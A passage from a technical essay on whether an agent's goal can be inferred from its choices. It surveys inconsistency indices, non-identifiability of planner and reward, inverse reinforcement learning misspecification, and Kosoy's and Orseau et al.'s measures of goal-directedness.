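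The answers also depend on how many times we offer each pair. Suppose the agent chooses in the same proportions, but we offer A and C 60 times instead of 20. It picks C over A 33 times, so the ranking A, B, C now contradicts 43 choices while B, C, A contradicts 41, and the ranking with the fewest contradictions puts B first. If we instead offer A and B 100 times and leave the other pairs at 20, logistic fitting puts A first, at about 0.83 against 0.63 for B. We could offer every pair equally often, but nothing about the agent justifies that choice. If the agent really did choose according to the logistic formula, the numbers of trials would affect only how precisely we could estimate its utilities.

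The logistic model fits these data badly. It predicts that A will beat B about 8 times out of 20, B will beat C about 14 times and C will beat A about 7 times. Each prediction is too low by almost 4, because no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle. A standard statistical test would reject the model, since a misfit this large would occur only about twice in a thousand experiments if the model were true. This is a good reason not to trust the logistic favourite, but it doesn't support A, because the ranking A, B, C also fits badly, contradicting more than a third of the agent's choices. Under the fitting proposal, the best fit is used even when every fit is poor.

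### Perfectly symmetric cycles

Now suppose the agent faces each pair 20 times and picks A over B, B over C and C over A 12 times each. Counting contradictions gives the same three-way tie as when the agent makes each of these choices once, with 28 contradictions for each of the tied rankings and 32 for each of the other three. Logistic fitting gives a single answer, that all three options have equal utility, because each option won exactly half its trials.

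The logistic fit is unique, but it describes an agent that chooses at random. The fit would be the same if the agent always followed the cycle, picking A over B all 20 times and likewise for the other pairs. That agent would be perfectly predictable, but the fitted utilities would still give every choice a probability of 50%.

Apesteguia and Ballester argue that ties hardly ever happen. If we treat the frequencies of choices as continuous quantities, the datasets with more than one best ranking take up no volume among all possible datasets, just as a line has no area. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold when each menu appears only once, though ties become rarer as the number of options grows. With three options and one choice per pair, there are eight possible datasets, and two of them are cycles in which three rankings tie for best. The argument also assumes that datasets are drawn at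 random. A machine built to step from A to B to C and back to A produces a tie every time, because its choices are symmetric.

Symmetric cycles can also keep the best-fitting ranking from converging. If the agent has a 60% chance of following the cycle at each choice, the three tied rankings will rarely have exactly equal scores in a real experiment, and the lead will keep changing by chance however many choices we observe. The logistic utilities do converge, to indifference. For consistent choosers, *Recovering utility* (2023) gives a more useful convergence result. It describes a series of growing experiments in which well-behaved preferences fitted exactly to a subject's choices approach the subject's true preference, assuming the subject has one.

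The table shows how well each measure meets the four demands when choices conflict. The last column assumes that the list of options is short and that the agent's choice frequencies stay the same.

| Measure | Best fit exists | Unique | Independent of the fitter's choices | Converges with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat, Varian | with a short list of options; rarely or never with divisible goods | not in general | no, depends on prices | unless rankings tie |
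| Houtman–Maks | yes | not if rankings tie | no, depends on trials per pair | unless rankings tie |
| Swaps | with a short list of options; not with divisible goods | not if rankings tie | no, depends on trials per pair | unless rankings tie |
| Logistic likelihood | unless one group of options beats the rest every time | yes, apart from the zero point | no, depends on trials per pair and the assumed curve | yes |

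The money pump index is not included because it doesn't select a utility function. The other measures all depend on choices the fitter makes, and which measure to use is also the fitter's choice.

### Can axioms settle which measure to use?

A defender of the fitting proposal can reply that we can list the properties any reasonable measure should have and see which measure has them all, rather than picking one by taste. Apesteguia and Ballester did this with seven properties, for choices from a finite list of options.

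- Small changes in how often the agent makes each choice never cause a jump in the score.
- The score is zero exactly when a single ranking explains every choice.
- Pooling two sets of choices never gives a lower score than the weighted average of their separate scores.
- The possible datasets divide into as many regions as there are strict rankings, and within each region the score changes in a straight line.
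- For a small departure from a consistent ranking, only the order of the options on the menu matters.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- Choosing a poor option from a large menu counts as much as choosing it from two smaller menus that divide up the alternatives.

The swaps index is provably the only measure with all seven properties, apart from multiples of itself. This gives a principled reason to reject the price-based indices, which can treat two options differently just because one is cheaper.

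Houtman–Maks satisfies all the axioms except the last, so the choice between it and the swaps index depends on how compelling that axiom is. Suppose a person takes cocoa 6 times and coffee 4 times when only those two are offered. When tea is offered as well, the same person takes tea 10 times, coffee 5 times and cocoa once. Houtman–Maks selects the ranking tea, cocoa, coffee, from best to worst, because it discards 10 choices, while tea, coffee, cocoa discards 12. The swaps index selects tea, coffee, cocoa, which needs 13 swaps, while tea, cocoa, coffee needs 15. The two methods disagree because of the five times the person took coffee when all three drinks were available. If coffee is ranked last, the swaps index counts each of these choices as two errors, one for each better drink passed over, and Houtman–Maks counts each as one.

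The last axiom requires us to count two errors. Apesteguia and Ballester also give a set of axioms that singles out Houtman–Maks, and under those axioms a mistake on a large menu counts only as much as the worse of its two parts. It seems right to count one error if the person's hand slipped, but two if they weighed coffee against each alternative and misjudged both times. The axioms make the disagreement precise, but we still have to decide which axioms to accept.

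In practice the two measures often agree. Apesteguia and Ballester applied them to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Among the 58 people whose choices conflicted, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.51 between the swaps index and Afriat's. The two measures still ranked some people differently. For example, one participant needed two discarded choices but five swaps, while another needed three of each.

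The straight-line axiom is a stronger assumption than it seems. Apesteguia and Ballester defend it partly because it links every dataset, however inconsistent, to a particular ranking. But whether every inconsistent agent has a particular ranking is the question the fitting proposal is supposed to answer. The axiom also excludes logistic likelihood, so someone who prefers that measure will reject the axiom. If an agent picks A over B with frequency $p$, the swaps score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which rises and falls in straight lines, while the logistic score is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is curved.

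Even if we accept all seven axioms, they select only a measure of fit, which may not single out one utility function. For example, the symmetric cycle still ends in a three-way tie under the swaps index. The index also loses some of its good properties when the options don't form a finite list. With divisible goods, it measures the volume of better bundles that the shopper passed over instead of counting them. Chen and colleagues show that this version can give a perfect score to purchases that no continuous, increasing utility function explains, which breaks the second axiom.

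Apesteguia and Ballester also defend their index without relying on the axioms. Suppose the agent has a true ranking but makes mistakes, and that for any two options, across the menus that contain both, it chooses the better one more often than the worse one. They prove that the true ranking then has the lowest swaps score, and that no other ranking ties with it if the agent has faced every possible menu. This result covers logistic errors and several kinds of random mistake. Houtman–Maks can get the ranking wrong under the same condition, as it does with the drinks data if the true ranking is tea, coffee, cocoa. Lu and Netzer, who extend the index to consumer budgets, find that a similar result holds for some models of imperfect choice but not for others.

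The theorem doesn't apply to our agent with 20 trials per pair because, whichever ranking we call the true one, the agent chose the worse option more often in at least one pair. An agent that often overlooks its favourite option can also violate the theorem's condition, even though it has a coherent ranking. So we need to know what kind of mistakes an agent makes before we can rely on the swaps index to recover its goal.

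## Separating the goal from the agent's mistakes

Suppose someone turns down dessert at noon and eats it from the fridge at midnight. They may want to eat healthily but have less self-control at night. Or they may want dessert but be too embarrassed to eat it in front of colleagues. Each explanation pairs a goal, expressed as a utility function, with a planner, the process that turns that function into actions, including mistaken ones. An observer sees only the actions, which depend on both the goal and the planner.

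Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions. They make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the agent's environment and its whole policy, so watching for longer would teach her nothing more. She then looks for a planner $p$ and a utility function $R$ compatible with the policy $\pi$, meaning that $p(R)=\pi$.

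### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Many pairs are compatible with the dessert eater's policy of refusing at noon and eating at midnight. Here are five of them.

| Planner | Utilities at noon | Utilities at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest utility | refuse 1, eat 0 | refuse 0, eat 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest utility | refuse −1, eat 0 | refuse 0, eat −1 |
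| Ignores utility, refuses at noon and eats at midnight | refuse 0, eat 0 | refuse 0, eat 0 |
| Picks the highest at noon and the lowest at midnight | refuse 1, eat 0 | refuse 1, eat 0 |
| Picks the lowest at noon and the highest at midnight | refuse 0, eat 1 | refuse 0, eat 1 |

The last two rows are the explanations we started with, weakness at night and embarrassment at noon, which attribute different goals to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate. The perfectly rational planner in the top row is paired with Shah's contrived utility function, which rewards whatever the agent does. The anti-rational planner below it is paired with the same function with the signs reversed. All five pairs predict the same actions, so no measure of misfit can distinguish them.

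The planner that ignores utility would produce the same policy given any other utility function. So for every policy and every utility function, some planner produces that policy from that function, and behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret. Regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available, according to a given utility function. Whatever the helper does, there is a utility function under which their regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The person's behaviour hasn't ruled out any utility function, so that one could be the person's own.

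### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended pair

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its description length, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every compatible pair contains the agent's entire behaviour, because we can recover that behaviour by applying the planner to the utility function. So this measure doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs just because they have the behaviour written into them.

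The proof builds on this. Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$. A short program can apply $p$ to $R$ to get the policy $\pi$, and another short program can turn $\pi$ into $p_\pi$, the planner that ignores utility and always follows $\pi$. If we run one after the other, we get

$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c,$$

where $K$ is description length, 0 is the utility function that is zero everywhere, and $c$ is the length of the conversion. Suppose the pair we have in mind takes a million bits and the conversion takes 200. Then the planner that ignores utility, together with its empty utility function, takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and may take far fewer. The same argument works for the rational and anti-rational planners with their contrived utility functions.

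Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Any planner $p$ has a reversed planner $-p$, which maps each utility function to the policy that $p$ would produce for its negative. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives the same policy as applying $p$ to $R$, and the two pairs have almost the same description length because a short instruction converts one into the other. This is true of sensible pairs as well as degenerate ones. For example, if "wants to be healthy but is weak at night" is a simple explanation, then so is "wants to be unhealthy but fails at it, except at night".

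However, the inequality doesn't rule out the intended pair. A rule that always picks the shortest pair would select the intended one if it were even one bit shorter than every rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be much longer than the shortest one, which they only conjecture. They argue mainly that a sensible account of someone's mistakes must include a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner for these people would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

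The policy also doesn't contain much of this detail. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So anyone who writes down the intended pair must add information about whose judgement they are using. I find this plausible, but it isn't a proof. A proof would need a formal definition of a sensible pair, and finding one would come close to solving the original problem.

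The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a very long program, so simplicity would give the right answer. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short. This excludes rigged languages, but when several pairs have similar description lengths, which one is shortest can still differ between two ordinary languages.

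Some obvious repairs don't help. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores utility still does well, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring only the planner to be simple still allows the rational planner with its contrived utility function, and requiring only the utility function to be simple allows the function that is zero everywhere. Requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because a degenerate pair can split the behaviour between them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has nevertheless conjectured that a suitable simplicity requirement can identify an agent's goal.

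### Assuming particular mistakes

In practice, researchers avoid these problems by considering only a few kinds of planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for an agent who walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The agent may be wrong about which places are open, and may discount future rewards hyperbolically, multiplying a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means a more impatient agent.

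Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds. With $k=1$ and time measured in days, someone prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the \$100. A naive agent doesn't predict this change, so it makes plans it later abandons. A sophisticated agent predicts its own weakness and may take a longer route to avoid walking past a temptation.

Suppose one donut branch is 3 steps from the start and the café is 6 steps away. The route to the café passes a corner after 3 steps, and the other donut branch is 1 step from that corner. The agent walks to the corner and then turns off to that branch. What does it like best?

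If we assume a naive agent with $k=1$ and no noise, we can infer how its utility for donuts, $D$, compares with its utility for the café, $C$. At the start, the café must look better than the nearer donut branch, so $C/7 > D/4$. At the corner, the donuts must look better than the café, so $D/2 > C/4$. $C$ is therefore between 1.75 and 2 times $D$, which means the agent prefers the café even though it ate donuts.

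If the agent doesn't discount at all but wrongly believes that the nearer donut branch is closed, then it was heading for donuts all along and prefers them to the café. If we assume instead that the agent neither discounts nor has false beliefs, we can still explain the walk by saying that the agent likes the donuts at the further branch best. We can therefore draw three different conclusions about the agent's preferences from the same walk, depending on which mistakes we allow.

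Evans and colleagues assign a prior probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, rather than choosing one planner in advance. They update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each walk. They compare the results with people's judgements in three experiments.

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it liked the café. The people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the walk that ended in donuts, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for a detour to the café.
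- They gave other people no such background and asked them to explain the walks in their own words. These people mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation.
- They showed 50 people three trips, in which the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed.

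In the third experiment, we would infer that the agent prefers donuts if we counted contradicted choices, or if we used a model without hyperbolic discounting, which has to treat the café trip as noise. But the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so we can't rule out that people were evenly split. The 59% also depends on the prior, and rises if the researchers initially assign a lower probability to high levels of noise.

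A more basic limitation is that nobody could check either figure against what the agent wanted, because the agent was only a path on a map. The experiments show that the model and the people make similar assumptions. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

Given the same kind of data, economists often assume that the person always chooses optimally, and that choices look random only because the person is responding to things the researcher can't see. Under this assumption, nothing the dessert eater does is a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this tradition in its survey of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices.

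### Complete data and unlimited computation

In the Arbital essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues against the hope that we could learn the right planner with enough data and computing power. The essay considers a plan for making AI systems useful, in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences.

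Christiano simplifies the inference step by supposing that we have a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The representation needn't be a utility function. He thinks this problem is still wide open.

We normally choose between models by how well they predict, but the complete policy already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. If we want a system to do better than the person at getting what the person wants, it has to copy some of their behaviour and discard the rest as mistakes. The planner determines which parts to discard, but predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help us choose a planner. Christiano expects that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

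He also doubts that the brain has a single goal that we could discover by studying how it works. Evolution shaped human decision-making to produce descendants, so the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean when they ask what someone wants. He suggests that progress in cognitive science might show the question isn't well defined.

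Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors can be good enough in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust give an example in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Mistakes are fairly easy to recognise when people are driving to a known destination, but much harder to identify among a city planner's decisions.

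### How much a slightly wrong planner matters

Since nobody has a perfect model of human mistakes, we need to know whether a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct goal. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this question mathematically in a series of papers, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the answer depends on the planner. If the fitter assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, even the smallest departure from rationality removes any guarantee of finding the right goal. If the fitter assumes a logistic planner instead, the fitted reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. But the fitter can be sure of recovering how the agent ranks all policies only if the logistic assumption is correct except for the amount of noise.

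Both planners also include a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay, and a description of how actions change the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same way, to 1, when they are exact opposites. If the discount rate or the description of the environment is wrong by any amount, the fitter can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the functions are nearly unrelated. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had proved that both had to be exactly right, but had wrongly guessed that small errors would do little harm.

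Suppose, for example, that the fitter assumes a mouse has a discount rate of 0.9, meaning that it values a reward at 0.9 times its size for each step of delay. One reward function gives the mouse 1 for reaching some cheese. Another also gives it 900 for entering a burrow and −1,000 for leaving, which it must do one step later. At the assumed rate, the −1,000 counts as −900 when the mouse enters, so the burrow makes no difference and both functions fit equally well. But if the mouse's real rate is 0.89, the −1,000 counts as only −890, and visiting the burrow is worth 10, ten times as much as the cheese. A fitter who chose the second function would then have badly misjudged the mouse because of an error of 0.01 in the discount rate.

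*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the whole family of adjustments like the burrow one, and notes that no amount of data from one environment can rule them out without further assumptions. We could assume that the function without the burrow adjustment is the right one. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the allowed reward functions might avoid some of their results, but only if the true one is still allowed.

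Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. A logistic agent with an extremely weak liking for cheese behaves almost exactly like one with an extremely weak dislike of it, so a tiny error in the measured frequencies can reverse the inferred goal. These are all worst cases, though, and a typical error may do much less damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, but assuming a better one reduced them.

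Even a correct model of how a hyperbolic discounter plans isn't enough to recover its goal from its actions. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that we generally can't identify the optimal policy from such an agent's behaviour, however much of it we observe. With exponential discounting and a correct logistic planner, we could recover how the agent ranks every policy in its environment. Part of the problem is that an agent whose short-term and long-term aims conflict has no single standard for which policy is best.

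### More environments, internal evidence and added assumptions

One response that keeps the definition of a goal purely behavioural is to watch the agent in more environments. If we already know that the agent is perfectly rational, observing it in a wide enough range of environments can determine its reward function, apart from scale and zero point. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a reversed planner with a reversed utility function makes the same predictions as the original pair in every environment.

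The agent's beliefs are usually unknown too, as with the pizza drone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what the agent might do next under each combination of beliefs and rewards compatible with its behaviour. This can help with prediction, but it doesn't identify a single goal. Treating every compatible reward function as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that this isn't neutral, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of reward functions than others.

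Another response is to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only a very unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. These goals are exact opposites here, but either would explain her call.

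If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%. Another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. The code would show us her goal if we could be sure that each part does what its label suggests, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled. And if we need internal evidence to choose between two goals that fit the same behaviour, then behaviour alone doesn't define the goal. An agent might also have a desire that never influences its actions, which we could find only by looking inside the agent.

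Armstrong and Mindermann suggest adding what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must already rely on such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. We might assume, for example, that people tend to regret their mistakes. Then if the dessert eater groans after raiding the fridge, we count the raid as a mistake. The groan is behaviour too, but it supports this conclusion only if we also assume that groans express regret. We could instead train a program on examples of behaviour that people have labelled with the goals behind it, but then the assumptions would come from the people who wrote the labels.

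A definition of goals by fitting could include such assumptions. For example, it could say that an agent's goal is whatever reward function best fits its behaviour, assuming a logistic planner and a discount rate of 0.9. The definition would then need no evidence except behaviour, and the assumed planner couldn't be wrong, because the agent would have no goal apart from the fitted one. But someone else could choose a discount rate of 0.89 and attribute a very different goal to the same mouse, and the mouse's behaviour wouldn't show which rate was right.

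## Requiring the fitted function to be simpler than the behaviour

Another way to repair the fitting proposal is to accept a utility function only if it is simpler than a plain description of the behaviour it explains. This would exclude Shah's contrived function, which fits every agent because it contains the agent's whole policy, and so is about as complicated as the behaviour.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum post replying to Shah, argues for an informal version of this rule. A system optimises something only if we can predict it more efficiently by modelling it as an optimiser than by modelling it as a mechanism. We can predict Shah's twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that simulates the world and picks the action with the best consequences, defined as whatever the twitching causes, would be longer and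 predict no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code by hand, but it is usually much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win.

If "efficiently" refers to the observer's time and effort, the answer depends on the observer. Shah replied that for many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing a goal. "Efficiently" can also refer to the length of the program that makes the predictions, which depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Another commenter doubted that the test would be much use in practice. To apply it, we have to work out how the system behaves and compare this with what an optimiser would do, and by then we can probably answer our original question about the system directly.

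The shortest program that predicts the machine that goes from A to B to C and back to A is a list of three moves, so by this test the machine has no goal. The test is less clear about a mostly purposeful agent with a few lapses, such as the dessert eater. The shortest program that predicts its behaviour might be an optimiser with a list of exceptions, and the post gives no rule for how long that list can get before we should stop saying the agent has a goal.

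### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy has turned the idea into a formal definition. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$, where $g$ is a positive number, if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$$

also satisfies

$$C(\pi')\;\ge\;D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

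- $\zeta$ represents what the agent believes about its environment before it has observed anything.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$ is the average utility that $\pi$ would achieve if those beliefs were right. The first inequality therefore picks out the policies that do at least as well as the agent's own.
- $C$ measures complexity in bits.
- $\zeta_0$ is a default prior, which gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
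- $D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the default. It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if the agent completely rules out something that the default allows.

Any policy that performs as well as the agent, including the agent's own, must be at least $g$ bits more complicated than the agent's goal and beliefs together.

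This requirement excludes the contrived function. Suppose a policy is a table of 1,000 random actions, which takes 1,000 bits to write down. A function that rewards following the table has to contain the table, so it might take 1,010 bits. If we substitute the policy itself for $\pi'$, the second inequality requires 1,000 to be at least $1{,}010+g$, and no positive $g$ satisfies this.

A commenter asked how any policy could be much more complicated than its utility function, since a short program can turn the utility function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses a similar argument. Kosoy avoids the problem in two ways, depending on what $C$ measures.

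In her bounded version, $C$ takes computation into account. She represents a policy or utility function as a circuit that runs once per step, together with a program that builds the circuit. $C$ is a weighted combination of the program's length, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through every string of $n$ bits adds roughly as much to $C$ as writing $n$ bits into the program.

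Suppose an agent gives the 40-bit answer to a puzzle that can only be solved by trying every possibility. A utility function that checks the answer might have a complexity of 15 bits. A policy that gives the right answer must either store it, which takes 40 bits, or search through about $2^{40}$ possibilities, which also adds about 40 bits if the base-2 logarithm of running time has a weight of 1. With the default prior, $g$ is then about 25. The agent has a high $g$ because solving the puzzle is much harder than recognising a solution.

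In the unbounded version, $C$ is description length alone, and $\zeta_0$ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. Kosoy at first thought this version couldn't work, because of the short conversion. She then noticed that the Solomonoff prior can't be computed, although every environment in it can. So no program can compute the best policy exactly from this prior and a utility function.

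Ignoring computation has a drawback, though. A commenter on *The learning-theoretic agenda: status 2023*, where Kosoy presents a later version of the measure, warned that some very agent-like programs might get low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. For example, a program that tries every plan in a small known world and keeps the best one is hardly longer than a description of the world and the goal.

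### Hiding the behaviour in the agent's beliefs

We can also make any policy look sensible by contriving a prior instead of a utility function, such as a prior under which the agent is convinced that doing anything else leads to disaster. The term $D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)$ is meant to prevent this, but as written it seems too weak.

Suppose an agent chooses its actions from a long table of coin flips. We let $\zeta$ put one eighth of its weight on the default prior $\zeta_0$ and the other seven eighths on a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent first departs from the table, and 0 afterwards. The divergence penalty for this prior is at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, however long the table is, because the divergence only penalises $\zeta$ for giving little weight to environments that are likely under $\zeta_0$. The utility function is simple because it adds up the rewards.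 If each step counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, any policy that does as well as the agent's must match at least its first 1,900 or so flips, which takes about 1,900 bits to specify. An agent that acts at random would therefore get a very high score.

Kosoy's later version doesn't have this gap. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write it as

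$$g(\pi)=\sup_{u,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(u,M)\Big),$$

where the minimum is over policies that do at least as well as $\pi$, and $M$ is a universal computer whose programs determine the prior. A prior that strongly favours the coin-flip world now needs a computer with the flips built into it, so $K(u,M)$ rises by about as much as we gain. Random policies score near zero, as Kosoy intended. At the other extreme is AIXI, an idealised agent that learns and plans with unlimited computation, which has an infinite score.

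An incoherent agent's score depends on how its choices conflict. The machine that goes round in circles scores close to zero, even though a utility function over transitions fits it perfectly, because its policy takes only a few bits to describe and $g$ can't exceed the length of that description. A strong chess player who tries to win on even days and lose on odd days would score high, because a utility function over histories can include the calendar with a few extra bits, which makes the inconsistency part of the fitted goal.

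Lapses can also change which goal the definition assigns. Suppose a player plays brilliantly for 30 moves and then always resigns. If the goal is to win, every other policy does at least as well, even resigning on the first move, so the player's score isn't positive. If the goal is to have a strong position after 30 moves, the score is high. The definition therefore favours the goal at which the player looks competent, even if the player wanted to win but lost their nerve.

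The same feature rules out the reversed goals from the last section. Someone who tries to win doesn't also count as trying to lose and failing, because almost any policy would be at least as good at losing. Kosoy in effect assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. This is reasonable for a chess program, but it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.

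### Does a high score mean a definite goal?

A high score means some utility function explains the agent well, but another might explain it equally well. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents nevertheless have well-defined priors and utility functions.

Her formal statement starts with a utility function $U$, a prior $\zeta$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. It says that there is some threshold $g$ with the following property. If a policy scores at least $g$ with $U$ and $\zeta$, and also scores at least $g$ with some other pair $\tilde U$ and $\tilde\zeta$, then

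$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\tilde\pi^*}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi^*}[U]-\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is any optimal policy for the original pair and $\tilde\pi^*$ is any optimal policy for the other pair. So if we mistakenly chose the other pair and pursued it perfectly, we would lose at most $\varepsilon$ by the standard of the original one.

A commenter objected that this wouldn't let us infer $U$ from the agent's actions, because different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, a difficulty Ng and Russell had run into.

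Kosoy replied that she wanted to produce behaviour that serves the unknown $U$, not necessarily to recover $U$ itself. If pursuing either of two functions serves both, it doesn't matter which we choose. When the agent's policy is already optimal, we can just copy it. She hoped for a more useful result about agents that do as well as their limited computation allows, so that a helper with more computation could do better at the same goal.

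In the same reply, she said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although another version might work. So the hope that clever agents have definite goals is still unproven. Even if a version of the inequality were true, it would only concern average performance under $\zeta$, so two utility functions could satisfy it and still have very different optimal actions in situations that $\zeta$ treats as extremely unlikely.

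The conjecture also does not cover agents with low scores. The threshold may be different for each choice of $U$, $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$, and below it two utility functions can have equally good scores but conflicting optimal policies. The machine that circles through A, B and C scores close to zero whether we say it likes A or likes going in circles.

The choice of programming language also matters when scores are low. Kosoy points out that changing the language shifts $g$ by at most a constant, whereas it can completely change an older measure of machine intelligence devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. If the constant is 200, the shift matters little when $g$ is a million, but a $g$ of 5 might not even be positive in another language. Some incoherent agents score highly, like the chess player with the calendar, but an agent whose conflicts have no simple explanation may score too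 low for the conjecture to apply, even if some version of it is true.

### The odds that a system is an agent

Instead of subtracting one complexity from another, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent. A device, in their terminology, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent chooses the best actions for some utility function, apart from random lapses. They assume that every system is one or the other, start with even odds, and update with Bayes' rule:

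$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability that the candidate agents give to the observed path, weighted by their prior probabilities, and $M_d$ is the same average for the candidate devices.

This comparison excludes the falling stone, even though its supposed goal of getting as low as possible is easy to state. That goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far simpler than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that defines the network.

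Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move according to what was in front of it and the direction of its last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. In the table, "surprise" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the devices or agents assigned to the path, so a lower value means a better fit.

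| Path | Surprise, devices | Surprise, agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | close to 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | close to 1 |
| Changes balloon on the way, one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | close to 0 |
| Changes balloon on the way, several goals allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | close to 1 |
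| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The two rows about changing balloons describe the same path. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the path looks like the work of a device. If an agent may change its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, the path is almost certainly the work of an agent. Whether we say that an agent with inconsistent aims has no goal or a series of goals therefore depends on the prior we chose.

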